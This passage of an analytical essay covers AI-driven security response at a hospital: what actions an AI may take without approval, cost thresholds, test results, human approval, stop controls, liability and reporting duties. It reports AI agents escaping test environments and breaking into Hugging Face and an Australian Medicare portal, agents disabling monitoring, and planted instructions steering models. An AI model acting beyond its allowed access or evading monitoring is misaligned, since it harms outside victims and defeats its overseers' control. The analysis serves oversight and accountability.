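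A nurse who loses access during a shift needs help within minutes. The person on duty should be able to confirm her identity and restore at least the access she needs to treat patients. Within a few days, someone who did not make the original decision and who can correct her record can review the case more fully. If the alarm was wrong, the hospital should say so to everyone it told about the suspicion. Contractors and patients can be flagged too, for instance when they use the hospital's website, and they need a way to appeal that doesn't require a staff account.

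The hospital and its security firm should also use successful appeals to correct the system. If several night nurses win appeals against alarms from the same rule, restoring their accounts one by one will not stop the rule from flagging the next nurse.

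## Which defensive actions may a system take without a person's approval?

The hospital can let software make some of the decisions about how to respond to an alarm. It has to choose which ones before an attack, because the analyst on duty at 3 a.m. will have no time to do so.

### Six kinds of action

An opinion article in TechRadar divides what a security model can do into four levels: observe, analyse, recommend and act. The author, an engineer who works on AI security standards, would usually start a new system on the first two, and would require sign-off, logging and a plan for undoing every action. But "act" covers both disconnecting one laptop and switching off a patient-record system, so that level is more useful if divided further by how many people an action affects and how easily someone can reverse it.

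| Action | Hospital example | Who feels it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the login records | Nobody's work stops | Nothing to reverse |
| Advise | Suggest that the analyst disconnect a laptop | Nobody, unless she agrees | Ignore the advice |
| Contain one computer or account | Disconnect a payroll laptop | Usually one person | Reconnect it, in minutes |
| Change software or settings | Install a patch | Everyone who uses that software | Restore the old version, if the computer still starts |
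| Shut down a service | Switch off the patient-record system | The whole hospital | Restart it, perhaps over hours; delayed treatment may do lasting harm |
| Act on someone else's machine | Delete stolen files from an outside server | Strangers | Often impossible |

The order is only a rough guide, because everyone may depend on a single computer. If the system disconnects the server that checks passwords, nobody can log in. Losing an account can be just as disruptive. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) at first let its defensive agents delete accounts that an attacker had taken over. It withdrew the option because the attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine.

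Unlike the others, the last action in the table is usually illegal. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims trying to recover their files. CISA 2015 lets a private organisation defend its own systems, and those of others who consent, but it excludes measures that break into or substantially harm anyone else's. Britain and the EU countries have similar offences.

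A good reason for this is that attackers often work through computers they have already hacked, so the server holding the hospital's files may belong to a dental practice that doesn't know it has been hacked. The hospital can ask the server's owner, the hosting company or the police to act. Companies such as Microsoft have also won court orders to seize criminals' web addresses, and governments can authorise their own agencies to go further.

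A system can also end up on other people's machines by accident. Just Security points out that OpenAI had tried to confine its models to a sealed test environment before they escaped and attacked other companies in 2026. A written ban is therefore not enough, and the hospital should also block the system from connecting to outside computers it has no reason to contact.

### The case for acting automatically

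Attackers can move faster than a person can respond. The average "breakout time", from a criminal's first access to their first move to another computer, was 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2026). The fastest was 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

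Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack on a global shipping company in February 2025. The attack was disrupted 14 minutes after the first observation, and the encryption stopped 68 seconds after it began. An alert analyst might approve a defensive step within 14 minutes, but would be very unlikely to do so within 68 seconds.

AI is likely to make this harder. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that attackers can use AI agents to run many operations cheaply and exploit slow patching, overworked security teams and the time people take to respond.

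CrowdStrike and Microsoft both sell automatic protection, so they benefit from alarming figures. A fast response helps only after someone has noticed the attack. Saving 20 minutes would have changed little in Mandiant's 2024 cases, where the median intruder went unnoticed for 11 days. Automatic action is most valuable when damage comes quickly and the signs are clear, as with ransomware that has started to encrypt files.

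### The case against

The obvious danger is a false alarm. *SecODD* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent detects a server renaming large numbers of files, as ransomware might. The agent disconnects the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account, which takes down a service that customers are using. The renaming was part of a migration that staff had approval to carry out. The agent had read the activity correctly but did not have the migration schedule.

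A correct action can also cause failures elsewhere. Suppose the hospital's system disconnects an infected computer that passes test results from the laboratory to the wards. The infection stops spreading, but doctors on every ward no longer get results and may not realise that any are missing.

Attackers can cause such failures on purpose. If the system locks any account after a burst of wrong passwords, someone who knows the surgeons' usernames can lock them all out without breaking into any account. Barnes (2026) warns in *OpenSec* that planted text can also cause a language model to isolate the wrong computer. The attacker could then use the hospital's own defences to disrupt it, without needing ransomware.

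### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation can balance these risks. Let p be the chance that an alarm is a real attack, F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and D the extra damage from failing to act when there is one. The expected costs are:

Acting = (1 − p) × F

Not acting = p × D

Acting is cheaper when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F ÷ (F + D)

The following costs are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on the computer.

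| | Office laptop | Clinical server |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of acting wrongly | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| D, cost of failing to act | $980,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold for acting | 2% | 33% |
| Expected cost of acting if p is 1% | $19,800 | $495,000 |
| Expected cost of not acting if p is 1% | $9,800 | $10,000 |

Alarms with 1% precision, like those from the hospital's detection system, therefore justify neither action. The hospital would need more evidence before disconnecting even a laptop.

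An AI investigator could supply some evidence about whether an alarm is real. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested one that correctly identified 97.1% of real attacks but also judged 85 of 319 false alarms to be real. If it did equally well at the hospital, an alarm it judged real would have about a 3.5% chance of being real. That is high enough to justify acting on the laptop without approval, but far too low for the server.

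But even the laptop result is misleading. The hospital gets about 1,000 false alarms a day, so the system would wrongly disconnect about 270 computers daily, at a cost of over $5 million. The rule allows this because it counts a saving of $980,000 for each of about ten real alarms. If all ten come from one break-in, the hospital saves that amount only once. Dividing it among the ten alarms lowers D to $98,000 and raises the threshold to 17%.

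The rule also compares acting now with never acting, although the alternative is often to wait for the analyst. D should then be only the damage that the delay would add. If waiting ten minutes would add $80,000 of damage, the laptop's threshold becomes 20%. The threshold also rises if the action might fail, as some actions did in the cyber range trial. If the action has a 50% chance of success, the server's threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

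The rule cannot account for every harm. A dollar figure for F hides the difference between a lost afternoon and a patient who dies because a monitor was disconnected. The hospital should set a fixed limit for such cases, such as a list of equipment that the system may never disconnect without a person's approval. But failing to act can also lead to deaths, since ransomware can close an emergency department. The list should therefore cover only the equipment that patients depend on directly, not everything labeled clinical.

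The rule also treats mistakes as independent. If a security firm uses the same system at 400 hospitals, a bad update could make it disconnect the same server at all of them in one night. The harm would be more than 400 times F, because ambulances could not divert to the next hospital.

Finally, nobody knows p very precisely. The National Academies note that generative AI lacks clear guarantees about how it will behave, which makes its risks hard to assess. A model that reports 80% confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time. The hospital can check by calculating what share of past alarms at that confidence were real, but the answer may change after every model update.

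### How well automatic containment works

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared human and automatic containment in a simulation of 73 attacks over two days. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alarm. Under the other, the system isolated a computer or account when the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alarms it classified as harmless and left the rest to a person.

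| | Person reviews everything | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% only reduced these mistakes to 1.3 a day.

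The automatic policy let the model isolate computers and close alarms. It missed attacks partly because the model closed the alarms they had triggered. The hospital could instead let the system isolate laptops quickly but send every other alarm to a person. This would keep much of the speed, but analysts would lose most of the time the automatic policy saved them.

Barnes gave four models more freedom. Each acted as the defender in 40 simulated incidents and could take up to 15 steps to search logs, read emails and contain the attack.

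| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with at least one wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often contained innocent computers or accounts as well. They took roughly half or more of their containment actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target. Planted instructions that fitted the situation influenced them in 15–25% of incidents.

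These models are about a year old, and newer ones may show more restraint. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Still, a test that scored the models only on spotting the attacker would have missed the problem.

Most results from real networks come from Microsoft. The company claims that its automatic disruption halts ransomware in three minutes on average, according to Cyber Security News. In one attack in early 2024, disruption started within two minutes of detection and protected more than 2,000 devices. Microsoft describes the product as acting only above 99.99% confidence.

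Under the threshold rule, a bar this high would make sense only if a wrongful action did nearly 10,000 times as much harm as a missed attack. But Microsoft has to consider mistakes across a huge number of customers, and it cannot know what each computer is for. A hospital that knows which of its laptops are unimportant can reasonably accept a much lower bar for those.

TechTarget quotes an earlier Microsoft report in which the share of ransomware attacks reaching the encryption stage had fallen threefold in two years. Automatic disruption may explain part of this fall. However, the number of attacks Microsoft counted had also risen 2.75 times in a year. If many of the additional attacks were weak, the share would have fallen even without better defences.

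### Automatic repair

The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches, with no human help for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

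| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (63) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. In the final, teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier.

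In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later studied the teams' code and results. They count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, slightly more than DARPA announced. The accuracy of submitted patches ranged from 23% for one team to 100% for another. The most accurate team tested its patches by running the repaired program on many unusual inputs for five minutes, although it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

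Zhang and colleagues then gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents and had people check every patch that passed the automatic tests. Between 38% and 46% of those patches were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One patch gave images the wrong colours at their edges, and another introduced a memory leak. A hospital that installed every patch that passed would have installed these too.

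The evidence supports letting AI write patches, but not letting it install them on important systems without human review. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important software and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. The teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A patch that the software's maker has already tested is a different matter, as the hosting companies' quick automatic updates for PHP showed.

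### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small update to its security software on Windows computers around the world. The software had only 20 inputs, but the update instructed it to read 21, so it tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the update through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Delta Air Lines and others later sued.

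*SecODD* cites this mistake only as an example of security software causing a failure, and neither an AI system nor a false alarm was to blame. But it shows what can happen when one supplier can change millions of computers at once. An AI security system with permission to install patches or alter settings at many organisations would have the same reach. It might also make changes more often, with less time for anyone to check them.

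If CrowdStrike had staged its rollout, sending the update to 1% of computers first and waiting two hours, the crash would have reached perhaps 85,000 computers before the company withdrew the update. Staging makes the other 99% wait longer for protection. During a fast-moving attack, a supplier might reasonably shorten the first stage to 15 minutes, but should not skip that stage, because a computer that crashes at startup will usually do so well within that time.

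### Is human approval a real check?

One of GAO's policy options is to require human authorisation for consequential actions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's cyber security work, argues that automated defences still need people. He says a system with bad or incomplete data can make flawed decisions that create new weaknesses.

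But a person can approve an action without really checking it. If the hospital asked its one analyst on duty to approve an action for each of the day's 1,010 alarms, she would get a request every 86 seconds, or about 340 in an eight-hour shift.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best evidence on what happens next. Claude Code is an AI programming agent that used to ask users before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

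Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A safeguard classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring their approval in addition to the classifier would have made very little difference.

Anthropic wanted to make the classifier the default, so it has a reason to like these results. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own at stake. An analyst who knows the hospital might do better, though she would face the same stream of mostly harmless requests. Even after Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7% of the synthetic examples that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used to attack it.

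People did pay more attention to some requests. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. They may have rejected plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but the difference suggests that the hospital should ask its staff for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

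Approval is a check only if the analyst has enough time to investigate, evidence other than the model's own summary, and the freedom to refuse without justifying herself to a manager every time. The hospital can test this by occasionally sending her requests that she ought to refuse but that would do no harm if she approved them. If she approves most of them, the hospital should cut the number of requests she handles before it blames her.

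The security system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. It could disconnect an office laptop after five minutes without a reply. For the hospital's patient-record system, it should keep calling people, because disconnecting those records could force the hospital to close.

### Limits, reversal and a way to stop

The hospital can make many decisions before any alarm arrives. *SecODD* borrows an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Its security proposals include requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and limiting the system to giving advice when it lacks the schedule of planned changes. A system that repeatedly makes mistakes about the same kind of important computer would also lose the power to act on computers of that kind.

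Separate software should enforce such limits. According to the TechRadar article, a model should not decide what it is allowed to do, because text that fools the model could then also expand its powers. If the model sends a request to disconnect a heart monitor, for example, a simple program checks the request against a fixed list and rejects it.

A cap on the number of automatic actions would limit the damage from a bad update or a provoked shutdown. The hospital might allow ten automatic disconnections an hour. A real attack could spread to more computers than that, so the system should alert a person when it reaches the cap, and that person can raise it. Claude Code has a similar safeguard. It goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

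Narrower actions also help. When the ward computer sends data to an unfamiliar address, the system could block only that address and leave the computer connected to the ward. That would stop a thief. If the data were just going to the maker of the heart monitors, they would arrive a few hours late, and the nurses would still have their readings.

Making an action reversible lowers F. If an automatic undo cut the cost of wrongly disconnecting a laptop from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes adding to the incident record a script that undoes each action, and first testing the action on a simplified copy of the network for knock-on failures. The hospital could also make containment expire after an hour unless an analyst renews it, although a patient attacker might wait out the hour.

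A method for reversing an action is useless if the action blocks the reversal from reaching the machine, as the CrowdStrike update did. When the system disconnects a laptop, it should therefore leave one protected connection that staff can use to restore the laptop.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the system itself. The TechRadar article recommends that the organisation prepare for this before even a trial begins. Staff should practise the shutdown and know how to cancel the system's passwords, disable its connections and block it from the network. They should also know how long each step takes and which one person can order the shutdown without calling a meeting.

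The stop control must not depend on anything the system can change. If it needs a login that the system can suspend, or runs over a network that the system can shut down, it may fail when the hospital needs it. An attacker would also want it, because it switches off the defences. The hospital could keep it on a separate device with its own login, and set the device to phone the head of IT security and the security firm whenever someone uses the control.

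Stopping the system does not reconnect the computers it has already cut off. Staff need a list of those computers, ordered by how urgently patients need them, and someone on duty who can reconnect them.

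## Who is answerable when an AI security system does harm?

After people stop an AI security system that has disconnected the wrong computer, someone may still have to answer for the harm by explaining what happened, repairing the damage or paying for it, or accepting punishment. These duties can fall on different people or organisations. If the mistake injures a hospital patient, the AI company might hold the only records that explain it, while the hospital pays the patient and nobody has committed a crime.

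| Party | Explain | Repair or pay | Face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Which model ran, what it did, and when staff found out | Damage from its own tests, and its share of damage from a faulty model | Fines for breaking safety or consumer law; prosecution if staff meant the system to break in |
| Security firm | How it set up the service | Whatever its contract allows, plus injuries its carelessness causes | Regulatory fines |
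| Hospital | What it allowed the system to do, and how patients were affected | Patients it failed to protect | Fines from health or privacy regulators |
| Outside tester | What the client authorised and what the tester touched | Damage beyond the agreed limits | Prosecution for knowingly exceeding permission |
| Individual official | What she knew and whom she told | Rarely anything, because her employer usually pays | Dismissal, or prosecution for her own crimes |

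### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day. The agents were looking for the answers to a cyber security test and got into five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

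Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the company to release full records of what the agents did and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power for defensive tools. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time. OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports on the attack.

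In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Later that month, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

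California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most serious case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. The 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not independently confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).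 No court has ruled on any of the claims.

California also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. OpenAI says it spends more than that every day reviewing old agent activity. A court could count violations differently, such as by counting misleading statements, but an order for OpenAI to change its testing or surrender profits would probably matter much more to the company.

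### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent read public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to reconstruct what happened next.

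| Date in Australia | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and nobody notices |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
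| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, and had known about it for at least the last 29. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, and a legal deadline might have made it report the breach sooner once it knew. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical people. According to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, Kwon also said that Altman did not know about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September.

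The government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. On 18 September, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim may also want to keep a breach quiet, so requiring an AI company to tell only the victim would not guarantee that anyone else finds out. Kwon agreed that this breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

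OpenAI apologised and says it now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). He promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, under legislation planned for 2027 (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the breach itself.

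### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had since reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government sites. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during testing.

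OpenAI's spokesperson says California has singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but his November case names only OpenAI. The number of incidents may explain the difference, as may the allegation, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping before they reached Hugging Face. But prosecutors and regulators can only compare companies that look for incidents and report them. If they punish the company that disclosed the most, others may look less carefully.

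### Why criminal law rarely fits

Liability under hacking laws usually depends on what a person intended or knew. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires the unauthorised access to be intentional. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, and Australia's main access offence is similar. A criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a bank meets these requirements, because the agent is his tool, but an engineer who starts a test expecting the agent to attack only practice machines generally does not.

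A company can also commit a crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove it through the acts and knowledge of its people. Australian law also lets a court find that a company intended an offence if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Even then, an employee, officer or agent must have carried out the act, and it is doubtful that "agent" here includes software.

Australia's police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but no court has examined that question.

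The rapid review asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not need to find a person who wanted the break-in, but they would still have to establish what precautions were reasonable. Edison (2026), in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, notes that the government has not defined how much a company would need to have known.

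Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also give them a reason not to ask about incidents, unless the law punished them for failing to ask.

### Who pays for the damage?

Victims can more easily seek compensation for negligence. They must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if:

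B < P × L

A company is also generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI might persuade a court that nobody could have expected the July attack, but any AI company would find it much harder to argue that about a later one.

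Negligence law has two other weaknesses for victims of cyber incidents. American courts often refuse such claims when the loss is purely financial. And if the victim is a customer, the contract usually limits what the supplier has to pay.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage is testing a contractual limit on liability. Delta says it lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss. Delta also says that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. If one untested update in 10,000 caused a loss that large, the expected loss (P × L) would be $50,000 per update, far more than the cost of testing it on one computer.

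Georgia law generally does not let a contract exclude liability for gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, along with part of its fraud claim, without deciding whether the claims were true. CrowdStrike blames Delta's own systems and decisions for the airline's slow recovery. The trespass claim is especially relevant to AI security systems. Delta says it had not permitted the update, and a supplier whose AI system exceeds its permissions could face the same argument.

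The EU's new product liability rules will help some victims more. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and treat software, including AI, as a product even if the customer uses it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. Neither can use a contract to avoid paying the victim.

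If a court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence and the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. These rules matter for AI because a victim, such as a patient, cannot inspect a model on a company's servers.

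However, the rules have large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property, or loss of data that they do not use for work. Hugging Face could not use the rules to recover the cost of its investigation, and neither could a hospital that had to cancel operations. Free open-source software is also exempt if it is not supplied as part of a business.

### What makes responsibility provable

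All these rules depend on evidence, which an organisation has to start collecting before an incident. If each agent has its own identity, as Franks advises, the organisation can tell from its records which one disconnected a computer. Each identity should also be traceable to the person or organisation that gave the agent its task.

The agent must not be able to change the records of its actions. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The hospital's protected log should therefore cover the system's actions as well as the data it reads and sends. Keeping a second copy with the security firm would make it harder for either the hospital or the firm to alter the evidence after a dispute begins.

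The AI company and the security firm should save the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings. AI models can give different answers to the same question, so replaying an incident once proves little. But if investigators replay it 100 times on each version, and the old version disconnects the ward computer twice and the new one 40 times, the update probably caused the disconnection. Investigators can't make this comparison if the AI company has deleted the old version.

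Finally, the named person who can order a shutdown must be told about incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team knew about the breach, but its chief executive did not. The named person can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a warning, but not for a warning that colleagues never passed on or a system that she had no power to switch off.

Records are of limited use if nobody looks at them until much later. OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of old data for incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Its new real-time alarms warn staff when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and are probably a cheaper way to find future incidents.

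### Duties to report

The main reporting duties already in force mostly cover organisations that suffer an attack, or AI incidents that cause serious harm.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive, as each country applies it | Important organisations, including many hospitals | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report within a month |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data, if a breach puts people at risk | Usually 72 hours |
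| EU's AI Act | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| HIPAA | American hospitals, after a breach of patient information | 60 days at most to tell patients |

California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. It probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, in which an agent got into a government system but seems to have hurt nobody. Yet regulators could learn a lot from such near misses. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify Australia, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

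Congress has not yet enacted a general duty to report incidents, despite the White House task force's October announcement on incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting.

Also in October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate AI models. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices concern agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or human oversight meant to limit them. They fall into five phases:

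- preparing for an incident
- detecting it, for example by watching for unexpected activity
- responding, including by shutting down the unwanted behaviour
- recovering, which includes confirming containment before agents go back to work
- reporting it, including to the government

A developer that had followed these practices would probably have found the Medicare breach and told Australia sooner. Ignoring them carries no penalty, but they may still matter in court, where a victim could cite them as evidence of what a careful developer does. They are less useful to a hospital, since they cover training and evaluation, not customers' everyday use.

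Companies may report harm more readily if they do not fear punishment. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended barring regulators from using the information in required reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection seems reasonable for a company that reports quickly and fully. But the company often holds nearly all the evidence, so an independent investigation may fail. The protection should not cover late or misleading reports, and it should not stop victims from using the facts to claim compensation.

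### Strict liability or shared fault?

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm caused by its AI system even if the developer had been careful. Under fault-based liability, a court would decide who had been careless and could divide the damages among the developer, the security firm and the operator.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes a good argument for putting more responsibility on developers. It says they have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and are less able to prevent harm. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in British safeguards. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside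 an AI company. It would also make developers pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, which would give them a reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

The main problem with holding developers strictly liable is that they do not control how customers use their models. A hospital that knew the developer would pay for every mistake would have less reason to keep its heart monitors off the list of equipment the system may disconnect. The developer might respond by charging hospitals more or refusing to serve them. Strict liability would also do little for people harmed by an open-weight model if its developer had no money or was outside the court's jurisdiction.

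Dividing the cost of the harm according to fault gives everyone a reason to be careful. But it can lead to years of argument over logs and settings, and a large supplier can use its contract to shift its share onto a small customer.

The best rule depends on whether anyone else could have prevented the harm. Hugging Face and Services Australia never chose to use the agents that broke into their systems, and OpenAI ran those agents itself. Strict liability suits cases like these, where a developer's own training and tests harm outsiders. It should cover the reasonable costs of investigation and repair, which are the main losses in such cases. Dividing liability by fault suits systems that a customer has bought and configured, provided that contracts cannot reduce a careless supplier's share to almost nothing. A party that failed to keep the records it promised should have to prove that it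 was not at fault.

### A wrongful shutdown at the hospital

Suppose a hospital's AI security system mistakes the heart monitors' maintenance data for stolen data and disconnects the ward computer. The nurses lose the monitors' readings for 20 minutes, and a patient suffers a lasting injury.

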